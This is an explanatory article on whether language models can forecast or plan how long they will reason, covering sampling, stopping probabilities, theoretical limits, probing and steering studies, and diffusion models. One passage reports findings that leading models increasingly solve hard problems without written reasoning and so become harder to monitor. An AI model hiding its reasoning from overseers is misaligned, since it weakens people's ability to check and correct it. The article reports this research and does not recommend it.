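# Can language models plan in advance how much they will reason?

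## What would it mean for a model to plan its reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and computes which token is likely to come next. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives its answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines the term only by this written working and warns against assuming that such models reason as people do. OpenAI popularised the design with o1 in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and described how it had trained the model. Reasoning has since become standard in new models.

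A model's reasoning length is the number of tokens it writes before its final answer, which may be a few dozen or tens of thousands. Users pay for these tokens and wait while they appear, so it would be useful to know the number beforehand. But the model writes one token at a time and cannot read what it has not yet written. Whether it can still plan how much it will reason depends partly on what counts as a plan and partly on how the model generates its reasoning.

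### From question to answer

To process the question "What is 17 × 24?", software splits it into tokens, and the model passes them through a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. At every position in the text, this produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the model has computed there. The hidden state at the end of the prompt can contain information from the whole question, including that it is a multiplication of two two-digit numbers. Any estimate of how long the working will be must be encoded in hidden states like this one, because the model has not yet written any working.

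The model then turns the hidden state into a word. In the formal description in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that works this way is called autoregressive.

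A setting called temperature governs how random the draw is. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the working has reached 408, the right answer, and only two tokens have any real chance of coming next. One is "Wait", which would start a check. The other is the end-of-thinking token, which would close the working. If "Wait" scores one point higher, then at a temperature of 1 it has a 73% chance of being chosen, and the working has a 27% chance of ending there. At a temperature of 0.6, the chance of ending falls to 16%. As the temperature approaches zero, that chance also approaches zero, so the check becomes nearly certain.

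A single draw can add a sentence or a page to the working. One run of the multiplication may stop at 408, while another splits 24 differently, reaches 408 again and only then stops. This variation in length among runs of the same prompt is the within-prompt spread. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each question, at the temperatures that the developers recommend (1.0 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, 0.6 for the others), and found that reasoning length varied without any instruction to write more or less. Because of this spread, even an ideal forecaster could give only a range of likely lengths before the first draw, unless something later held the working to a particular length.

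The end-of-thinking token is an ordinary vocabulary entry with some probability at each step, and reasoning ends when the model samples it. The basic generation loop has no counter or target length. The probabilities at each step together determine how likely each length is, but this does not rule out foresight. DeepSeek-R1 uses a pair of tags to open and close its reasoning. After the closing tag, it generates its answer in the same way until a different special token ends the response.

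Sometimes a model fails to stop when it should. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found that a version of the model Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 tokens on an instruction-following benchmark with reasoning switched off, compared with 48,000 with it switched on. They suspect a fault, such as a missing stop token or endless repetition, and left this on/off pair out of their averages.

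### How training shapes length

How long a model usually reasons depends largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. In the version behind DeepSeek-R1, as Raschka describes it, the model writes a complete response to a problem with a checkable answer. A program then awards 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, using a symbolic checker for mathematics and a compiler or tests for code. A second reward covers the format of the response. There is no reward for the reasoning itself. DeepSeek tried including it in the training signal but stopped because it did not help.

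Training still adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in the model's reasoning. If attempts that include a second check are right more often, training raises the probability of the tokens that begin such checks, and the model becomes less likely to stop reasoning at those points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that average response length and performance both rose during the training of R1-Zero, a preliminary version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The reward set no target length and gave no credit for knowing the length in advance, so if R1-Zero did come to encode a forecast of its length, it did so as a by-product of learning to get answers right.

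### Four abilities that look like one

A student in a timed exam starts a long algebra problem. As she reads it, she senses that it will take a while, but she hasn't estimated how long. If someone asked, she might say "twenty minutes". She might also write "20 min" in the margin and resolve to stop then, whether or not she has finished. When the twenty minutes are up, she either stops or keeps writing.

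The student's first impression corresponds to encoding a forecast, which means that the model's hidden states carry information about how long its reasoning will be, whether or not the model states it. Researchers look for this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of hidden-state values fitted to predict the length. Stating a forecast means writing an estimate when asked. Commitment means fixing a reasoning budget, in tokens, before the reasoning starts and treating it as binding. Adherence is how closely the actual length matches the budget.

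Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. The student may have a good sense of the problem and still give a poor figure, because turning that sense into minutes is a separate skill. A model faces the same difficulty with tokens, which people seldom mention when they write about how long a problem took. A student can also give a good figure while knowing nothing about the question. If most questions on the exam take about twenty minutes, a student who always says "twenty minutes" will often be right, so a fair test of stated forecasts has to compare them with that kind of constant guess.

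Predicting how long reasoning will take is also different from controlling it. The student may correctly predict that she will overrun, and still overrun. She may also finish on time without any foresight because an invigilator collects the papers at the bell, just as software can cut off a model's reasoning at a set number of tokens. Or she may fill a twenty-minute budget exactly by solving the problem in eight minutes and doodling for twelve. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep to token budgets in its prompt. That is evidence of how well it follows budgets, but it leaves open whether its hidden states had encoded the length it went on to write.

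A model that planned its reasoning in the full sense would estimate how much reasoning a question needs, set a budget based on that estimate, and reason in a way that depends on the budget. The claim that a model "knows" roughly how long it will take requires only that its hidden states encode a forecast. If that forecast has no effect on when the reasoning ends, it is a prediction rather than a plan.

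### Who needs to know

People who pay by the token have the most direct interest in knowing how much a model will reason. Providers charge the same rate for reasoning as for other output, and Wani and colleagues at Lenovo found that reasoning often makes up most of the total cost. When it makes up nearly all of the cost, reasoning for twice the expected length nearly doubles the bill. They also describe the token cost of reasoning as often unpredictable, and note that buyers must choose between a reasoning and a non-reasoning model without knowing whether the extra tokens will improve accuracy enough. These buyers need a stated figure or a reliable limit, so a forecast encoded in the model is useful to them only if someone extracts it.

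Operators who run models on their own machines care about these forecasts for a different reason. Wani and colleagues estimated that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, or about $0.38 a minute, whether it is busy or idle. Each token therefore gets cheaper as the machine fills up. An operator who knew which requests would finish soon and which would run long could pack them together more tightly. The model would not need to state the forecast in words or keep to it, and even a rough ranking of requests from short to long would help.

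Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, often with a fixed allowance of tokens for the whole task. An agent with 200,000 tokens that uses 150,000 on its first step may run out before it finishes. It has to divide the allowance before it knows how many tokens the later steps will need, which requires commitment and adherence as well as a forecast. Many users instead choose a looser effort setting, such as low or high, which indicates how thorough the model should be without specifying a number of tokens.

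### Why length is only a proxy for effort

All these measurements count tokens, an imperfect measure of effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), a comparison of human and model effort, calls token count a "coarse proxy" but uses it because it remains the standard measure in the field.

For some tasks, a good deal about the length of a model's reasoning can be predicted from the prompt alone. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested models on small formal tasks of adjustable size. On tasks such as finding which symbol is in the majority, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was almost always right with reasoning on, and its reasoning length grew in proportion to the size of the input, in line with a theoretical lower bound on the tokens required. On others, such as finding the largest number in a list, models were near-perfect without reasoning, and when they did reason, they wrote no more for longer lists.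 *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, found that token use generally rises as problems get harder, though it varies widely on problems that models rarely solve.

More tokens do not mean better work, however. Chen and colleagues sorted responses from eight model variants into five groups by length and compared their accuracy. The average correlation between length and accuracy was −0.59. This does not show that writing more makes models wrong, since hard problems produce both long working and wrong answers. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that token count mostly tracked difficulty on its puzzles. Token count had almost no correlation (−0.05) with a score for how efficiently the reasoning flowed.

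Tokens also differ in how much work they involve. Chen and colleagues applied the scoring step to the hidden state after every layer, which gave a provisional prediction at each depth. Predictions of words like "and" often settled in the early layers, while predictions of tokens that followed a plus or equals sign kept changing until the deep layers. The proportion of late-settling tokens correlated with accuracy at 0.69 on average, making it a much better indicator of accuracy than length. Every token still passes through every layer, so this proportion is also a proxy, though a finer one than length.

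Comparisons between models are harder still, because models differ in how much computation they use per token. In *OckBench*, the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of problems right, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 and got 67.5%. The small model wrote 4.4 times as many tokens, but it uses about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) per token and the larger one uses about 17 billion, so the small model used about 2.3 times as much computation.

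Models do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models, tested before their release, increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The researchers used mathematics problems and counted only solutions with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The hardest problems that any earlier model had solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

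OpenAI's research points to a general cause. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes to the architecture also help. One such change, which drew attention before Astra's release, is to run text through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation per token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that part of Astra does this, and that OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep the written reasoning legible. OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not by design.

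Raschka has a simpler explanation for the shorter working, available in Chinese translation in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. He says stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they backtrack less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

On either account, reasoning length depends on the model as much as on the problem, so a forecast that is right for one model will be wrong for another. The forecast also covers only written reasoning. Astra could correctly forecast that it will write almost no reasoning for a problem that would take a good student 40 minutes.

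## Does writing one token at a time rule out planning ahead?

The argument against planning is that when an autoregressive model writes the first token of its reasoning, the last token does not exist yet, and the program holds no draft of it. On this view, the length of the reasoning depends only on when the model happens to stop.

The premises are true. To see whether the conclusion follows, it helps to work out how the small chances of stopping at each token together determine the length of the text.

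### From stopping chances to lengths

Let $L$ be the reasoning length and $h_n$ the stopping probability at token $n$, which is the fraction of runs that end there among runs of the same prompt that reach token $n$. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) defines this probability for a single text, as the probability that a string ends immediately after a given beginning. In any one run, the probability depends on what the model has written so far, and $h_n$ is its average over the runs that reach token $n$.

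For the working to be exactly three tokens long, the model must fail to stop at the first token, fail to stop at the second, and then stop at the third. The chance of that is $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)h_3$. For any length $n$,

$$P(L=n) = h_n \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} (1-h_k)$$

Suppose a model has the same probability of stopping, $h = 0.001$, at every token. The mean length is $1/h$, or 1,000 tokens, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-h}/h$, or 999.5. A tenth of runs end within about 105 tokens, and another tenth go past 2,300. The forecast doesn't improve as a run goes on, because a run that has already reached 5,000 tokens still has 1,000 to go on average. An observer could learn and state the model's average length, but the model isn't planning, because chance alone determines when it stops.

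The same formula also allows every run to be exactly 1,000 tokens long, if $h_n$ is 0 for the first 999 tokens and 1 at the thousandth. Solving the formula for $h_n$ gives $h_n = P(L=n)/P(L \ge n)$, so every distribution of lengths has a set of stopping probabilities that produces it.

### Writing the number first

Now take a model that reads a prompt $x$, writes a number $n$, and then writes working $y$ that depends on that number. The probability of the whole output is

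$$P(n, y \mid x) = P(n \mid x)\,P(y \mid n, x)$$

If the second factor is zero for every working that is not $n$ tokens long, the model always writes exactly $n$ tokens of working. It is still autoregressive, because the number is ordinary text and the later tokens depend on it as they would on any other text. The length is random only until the model writes the number. Researchers have trained real models to write a budget first, though such models also have to learn to keep to it.

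This model could draw its number with the same probabilities that the die-rolling model gives to each length. The two would then produce the same lengths in the same proportions, so someone who recorded only the lengths could not tell them apart, even though only this model fixes its length at the start. Neither the one-token-at-a-time format nor a record of lengths is therefore enough to establish whether a model plans its length in advance. That depends on how much the early text and early hidden states determine the length.

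A model can keep such a plan only if it writes the plan down or can derive it from the prompt and the text so far. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that generate text one token at a time and can reread everything written so far. Such a program loses anything private it produces at one step, including a random choice, unless it explicitly carries it forward to the next. A standard language model does reuse its earlier hidden states, but it computes them from the text, so they hold no secret random choices. It therefore can't pick a length of 1,200 tokens at random and stick to it without writing the number down. It can, however, follow a learned tendency to spend about 1,200 tokens on proofs of a certain kind.

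### How much a prompt can reveal

The random draws put a ceiling on any forecast made from the prompt alone. The law of total variance splits the variation in length across many prompts and runs into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(L) = \operatorname{Var}(E[L \mid x]) + E[\operatorname{Var}(L \mid x)]$$

The first part is how much the average length differs from one prompt to another. The second is the average variance among runs of the same prompt, which measures the within-prompt spread. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average length for that prompt, $E[L \mid x]$, and even this perfect forecast leaves the second part unexplained. The largest share of the variance that any forecast from the prompt can explain is therefore

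$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[L \mid x])}{\operatorname{Var}(L)}$$

If average lengths vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens, and runs of the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1,500, the ceiling on the share of variance in length that can be predicted from the prompt is 9 ÷ (9 + 2.25), or 80%. If the prompts are of similar difficulty and the standard deviation of their averages is only 500, the ceiling drops to 10%, even though the model is the same. A score for length prediction therefore means little without knowing the mix of prompts and how much length varies between runs of the same prompt.

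The hidden state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so the ceiling applies to every linear probe fitted there. It also applies to an estimate the model states before it starts reasoning, unless the estimate then influences the reasoning. This exception distinguishes commitment from forecasting. Nobody can predict the length of the budget-first model's reasoning better than the ceiling allows until the model samples its budget, after which anyone can read the length from that number.

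The ceiling on forecast accuracy also rises as the model writes, because each token settles one of the random choices. After 500 tokens, a forecaster who reads the reasoning so far can usually do better than one who has seen only the prompt, whereas reading it never helps with the die-rolling model.

At a temperature of zero, the same prompt gives the same working every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The length then doesn't vary for a given prompt, so the ceiling on predicting it is 100%. But the length can still be hard to predict, even though the prompt fully determines it.

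### Finding the length by doing the work

One procedure takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27, and 18 from 28. A model that has to write out the sequence cannot choose its length, but the ordinary way to find the number of steps is to carry them out. A forecaster that doesn't do so has to rely on a memorised answer or a rough pattern.

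A model can carry out only limited reasoning before it starts writing. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that current language models do a fixed amount of processing for each token. A forecast made before the first token must come from the passes over the prompt, which go through the same number of layers whether the reasoning will take fifty tokens or fifty thousand. If those passes were enough to do the whole calculation, the model would not need to write it out. This limit rules out exact forecasts for some problems, but a rough forecast may need much less computation than a solution. For example, a person can tell that dividing a twelve-digit number by hand will take longer than dividing a three-digit one without doing either.

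A model's probabilities determine how likely every possible chain of reasoning is, so in principle they also determine the expected length. Calculating that length exactly means summing over all the chains. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar calculation, the chance that a text of $T$ tokens ends in a particular word. The number of texts to sum over is roughly the vocabulary size to the power $T$, which is $10^{50}$ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of only ten. Running the model 25 times and averaging the lengths takes far less computation, but still 25 times as much as the reasoning it is meant to predict.

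A model also cannot delete what it has written. If it writes that a problem will need 300 tokens and the problem turns out to need 900, the figure stays in the text. The model can add a correction or drop an approach that has failed, but the abandoned tokens still count toward the total and the correction adds more.

### Texts that are hard to write in order

Computer scientists have formalized how writing in a fixed order can make a text harder to produce. Their standard example is a text that gives a large number followed by its prime factors. A program that can fill in the text in any order picks two primes, multiplies them and puts the product in front. A program that writes from left to right must produce the product first and then work out the factors from the product alone. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if factoring is as hard as cryptographers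 assume, no efficient autoregressive model can closely match the distribution of such texts once the numbers are large enough.

This does not contradict the chain rule of probability, by which any distribution over texts can be written as a series of next-token probabilities. The right probabilities exist for the factoring text too, but, as Arnon and colleagues stress, the rule does not specify how much computation it takes to sample a token from them. They also give a general test for when left-to-right writing is feasible, which compares how random each next token is with how random it looks to any efficient program given the preceding text. An efficient token-by-token generator exists when the total difference is small but not when it is large, regardless of how developers train the model.

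A text that opens with the exact length of its own working has a similar structure. The count is easy to insert at the top once the working is written, but a model that must start with the count has to know beforehand how the working will turn out. Arnon and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that generators able to insert tokens anywhere can efficiently produce texts that left-to-right generators cannot. The budget-first model avoids the difficulty by making the working fit the number. The parallel with factoring is loose, though, because a length that is off by a tenth is good enough for most purposes, while a wrong factor is useless.

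Software could make an ordinary model's reasoning fit a chosen length by discarding every run of a different length, but this can waste almost everything the model generates. Only about one in 1,650 of the die-rolling model's runs is exactly 500 tokens long. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that exact conditioning on a property of the whole text can be hard even when a model gives the probability of the next token quickly. Developers therefore have to train a model to write to a budget, and the reasoning it learns to write may differ from what it would have written without one.

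Lin and colleagues proved one of the broadest results on the limits of autoregressive models. Some collections of texts, such as logic puzzles followed by valid solutions, are easy to check but hard to write in order, because the right probability for the first token of the solution depends on which solutions exist, if any do. Lin and colleagues show that for some such collections, no standard autoregressive model can give positive probability to every valid text and zero probability to all others, however much data or training it gets.

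The theorem assumes that the model's work per token and the size of its parameters grow at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. It also assumes that the hardest puzzles of this kind have no fast general solution, even for a program given a polynomial amount of precomputed advice for each puzzle size (NP is not contained in P/poly). The theorem concerns texts that grow without limit, so it does not give a length at which a particular model fails.

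Lin and colleagues also identify ways around this limit, each with a drawback. A model can score whole texts, but then sampling from it takes a lot of computation. It can store answers in a table, but the table would be enormous. Or it can generate intermediate symbols that are not part of the final text, but then calculating the probability of a given text takes a lot of computation. A reasoning model is close to this last kind, because it writes its working before answering. But a forecast of the working's length is made before the working exists, so the model can't use the working to make it.

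### What the next-token score contains

A result from the other side shows that next-token prediction can, in principle, contain a full view of the future. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare autoregressive models with energy-based models, which give one score to each complete response and make high-scoring responses more probable. An energy-based model looks ahead by construction, since it judges a response only as a whole. Blondel and colleagues prove that every such model has an exact autoregressive equivalent. If $r(s,y)$ is the immediate score for adding token $y$ to the text $s$, the equivalent next-token score is

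$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y)$$

where $s \oplus y$ is the text with the new token added, and $V$ combines the scores of everything that could follow. For the token that ends the response, nothing follows and the second term disappears.

Suppose the working for the multiplication in the previous section has reached 408 and there are only four ways to finish it: stop at once, or write "Wait" and then one of three different checks. If the four complete workings all have the same score, each should occur a quarter of the time. "Wait" must then have a probability of 75%, which requires a score $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, above that of the end-of-thinking token. "Wait" scores higher only because three of the four endings begin with it. A model with the right next-token scores has therefore taken those endings into account before writing any of them.

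The proof assumes that the model can store a separate score for every possible text, and that no response exceeds a fixed maximum length, at which the end token gets a probability of 1. The accompanying result about training assumes that it finds the best possible scores. Real models only approximate these scores. Blondel and colleagues show that if every next-token score is within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the mismatch between the two distributions over whole responses (measured by their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum length. For 10,000 tokens and an error of 0.001, the bound is 20, which is far too loose to guarantee a close match. Their experiments confirmed the theory on tiny models with small vocabularies and short texts, where they could calculate everything exactly. They also acknowledge that the formula requires the network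 to both score the next token and sum up all possible continuations, using only the preceding text.

Even a perfect model of this kind may have no estimate of how long its output will be. $V$ combines the scores of possible continuations without counting their tokens. The die-rolling model has exactly the right next-token probabilities for its own distribution of lengths, but these include only a constant chance of stopping at each step.

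### What training finds

Whether a real model learns to look ahead depends on how developers train it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution. They also set aside the popular objection that small errors build up. With a 1% chance of error per token, for example, a 200-token text has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. They think a model that makes such errors may still have learned a good plan and only failed to carry it out. They are concerned instead with teacher forcing, the usual way of training on existing text, in which the model sees the correct text up to each point and predicts the next token.

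A puzzle built to isolate the problem has several separate paths leading away from a central starting point, one of which ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model must write out the correct path from the start. Only the first step requires a choice, because each point after the start leads to just one other, which the model can look up in the list. The model can find the right first step by tracing the path backwards from the goal, since there is only one way to go at each point.

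Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct first step whenever it has to predict the second. It quickly learns to look up the second step from the first, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call a "Clever Hans cheat" after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. After that, only predicting the first step can teach the model to look ahead, and this gives a poor training signal because a nearly correct method scores no better than a guess.

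The researchers trained several models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles, until the models got every training example right. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal did far better, including ones trained from scratch. The researchers also tried removing the cheat by hiding the earlier part of the answer during training. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models could not learn even the training examples.

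Blondel and colleagues object that the best possible solution under teacher forcing does look ahead, so the failures must come from the difficulty of reaching it. They cite *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) as evidence that models fail because they learn spurious patterns, not because of a built-in inability. This is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, since a perfect learner would find the look-ahead solution on any task even though training did not find it on the one they studied.

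A model can take a similar shortcut with length. When a training text reaches "so the answer is 408", those words alone make it easy to predict that the working is about to end. A model can therefore learn to stop at sensible places by recognising a finished argument, without estimating at the start how long the working will be. Reinforcement learning of the kind behind DeepSeek-R1 uses text that the model itself wrote, so the model is not given the correct earlier steps. But this training does not directly reward an early estimate of length.

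Training can also encourage planning ahead, because the error at each token adjusts both the computation at that token and the earlier computations that fed into it. An early hidden state can therefore improve in ways that help with a much later token. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways a hidden state can become useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes something it does not need yet. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones. To measure the difference, they trained some models "myopically", blocking the adjustments that flow back from later tokens to earlier computations.

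They first built an artificial task in which some outputs required the sum of ten values, one for each of the ten preceding inputs. A small two-layer network could do this only if it computed each value in advance, when the input appeared. With normal training it did so, and its error was 0.0074 when every output required the sum. The myopic version had an error of 1.26, no better than always answering zero. The normally trained network computed the values in advance even when only 1% of outputs needed them.

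The difference was much smaller on ordinary English. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that could not use any information from earlier positions scored 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier hidden states came from breadcrumbs. In a second set of models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. The experiments used passages of 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about preparation across thousands. How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found short horizons for generating text from a grammar and longer ones for finding paths.

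Both routes are plausible for reasoning length. A hidden state that encodes "this is a hard algebra problem" helps the model choose its next word and also carries information about how long the working will be. A probe that predicts the length might be detecting a breadcrumb of this sort, which the model never uses to decide when to stop.

### Models that look ahead before they write

Some researchers have changed the procedure so that a model does look ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper from Apple, introduces a method called latent lookahead. Before the model writes a token, it feeds its hidden state back in as if it were the next piece of text, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Training pushes the first of these hidden states to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after, and so on. The states can also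 influence one another, so the prediction for a later token can change the prediction for the first.

This helps in Sudoku because an empty square may seem to allow either a 1 or a 3 until another square rules out the 1. On full-size puzzles, a two-layer model trained from scratch improved from 12.5% correct to 35.5%. On four-by-four puzzles it improved from 78% to 93.5%, while an ordinary model with 32 layers reached only 80%. The gain on mazes was slight, from 18.5% to 21.5%. When Noci and colleagues added the method to existing language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results were mixed and roughly matched those of ordinary training.

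Latent lookahead improves the choice of the next token but doesn't forecast a length. The number of steps is fixed in advance, and in the Sudoku experiments the researchers set it to the known length of the answer. The method shows that a model writing one token at a time can do extra computation before each token, though this requires running the network more often.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma departs further from the usual procedure. It adapts Gemma 4, an ordinary autoregressive model, to work on a block of positions, called a canvas, all at once. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the canvas starts full of random tokens. At each step, the model predicts every position, keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones. It usually finishes a canvas in 12 to 16 steps. If the response is shorter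 than the canvas, padding tokens fill the rest.

The padding shows the model's estimate of how long its response will be. Engels and colleagues asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, while many of the words were still uncertain, it assigned padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond the 55th. The finished response was 50 tokens long.

To turn these probabilities into one number, they treat the padding probability at position $i$, after step $t$, as the chance that the response has ended by then. Its complement, $1-p_t^{(i)}$, is the chance that the response is still going. Adding these up along the canvas gives the expected length:

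$$E_t[L] = \sum_{i=0}^{L_{\text{canvas}}} \left(1 - p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

If 45 positions are certain to hold text, the next ten each have an even chance, and the rest are certain to be padding, the expected length is 45 + 5 = 50. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, this estimate closely followed the final length after one step and was almost perfect after three.

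An autoregressive model's stopping probabilities also determine an expected length, but it is less convenient to calculate. The model's chance of still going after $i$ tokens is the product of $(1-h_k)$ for every $k$ up to $i$, and the sum of those products from $i = 0$ is the expected length. But at the start, the model outputs only its chance of stopping at the first token. The later stopping probabilities depend on text it has not yet written, whereas DiffusionGemma produces a value for every position in a single step.

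DiffusionGemma can also revise an early answer. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below and corrected the answer to 8. But it sometimes failed to change an early answer, most often when the change would have meant shifting all the text that followed.

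This tendency makes the length result harder to interpret. If the model predicts padding with high confidence after the first step, those positions may stay as padding, and later steps must fit the text into the remaining space. The estimate could therefore be accurate partly because it sets the length rather than just predicting it.

The test was also easy. The prompt stated the number of sentences, and explanations of photosynthesis vary little in length per sentence, so a person could have made a similar guess. The responses also fitted on one canvas, which holds 256 tokens. For longer responses, DiffusionGemma finishes one canvas, adds it to the prompt and starts another, so it is autoregressive between canvases. Reasoning of 10,000 tokens would take about 40 canvases, and the lack of padding on the first would show only that the reasoning continues past it.

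The experiment also doesn't show that refining all positions together gives a model more foresight than writing them in order. DiffusionGemma's estimate is visible in its output, while an autoregressive model would have to hold any estimate in its hidden states. A probe fitted to Gemma 4's hidden state at the end of the same photosynthesis prompt might predict a length of about 50 tokens just as well.

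## Is the length already encoded before the first word of reasoning?

Probes like this, fitted to reasoning models, predict reasoning length well from the question alone. To call this planning, researchers would also have to show that the model uses the information. Experiments on rhyming verse illustrate the difference between encoding information and using it.

### Preparing a rhyme

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an opening line that ended in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its hidden states already contained components associated with "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" component, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed. When they added a component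 for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

This evidence came from a few examples in one proprietary model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?*. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation to see whether the output changes. To find a direction that leads from one rhyme to another, they averaged the hidden states at the end of many first lines for each of the two rhymes and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at a single position near the end of the first line changed the rhyme several words later, even in some models with 1 billion parameters.

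In most of these models, the steering worked at the last word of the first line. That word sets the rhyme, so a model could use it at the end of the second line without having chosen a rhyme beforehand. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because any information about the rhyme there must come from the model's own processing.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break. The probes found information about the rhyme in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui also used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from a run on a different prompt. But when they replaced the hidden states at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B regularly adopted the new rhyme. It did so in 67% of its couplets,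 compared with 1% for Qwen3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. The same replacement at the last word of the line changed the rhyme at least 75% of the time in all three models.

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore encoded the rhyme at the line break but hardly used that copy of it. Even when a probe accurately reads information from a hidden state, researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

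Outside verse, there is less evidence that models prepare particular words far ahead. Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, but they did no better than guessing from token frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measured how much information the model's processing of the prompt shares with the hidden states that later determine each new token. In small models trained on an artificial grammar, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but on a path-finding task it stayed high. In the short version of that task, it was higher for the second step of the path than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

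Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, far beyond any of these distances. But a model can encode a length without preparing particular words, because representing a question as hard already carries information about how long the reasoning will be.

### Predicting length from the question

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this question. It used MATH, a set of math problems sorted into five difficulty levels. The main models were QwQ-32B and four smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, built on Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models begin their reasoning with a start-of-thinking token, at which point they have processed the whole question but not generated any working.

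Sheng and colleagues recorded the hidden state at this position, let the model solve the problem, and counted the tokens in its reasoning. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each layer of the model:

$$\hat{W}, \hat{b} = \arg\min_{W,\,b} \; \lVert Y - (HW + b) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert_1$$

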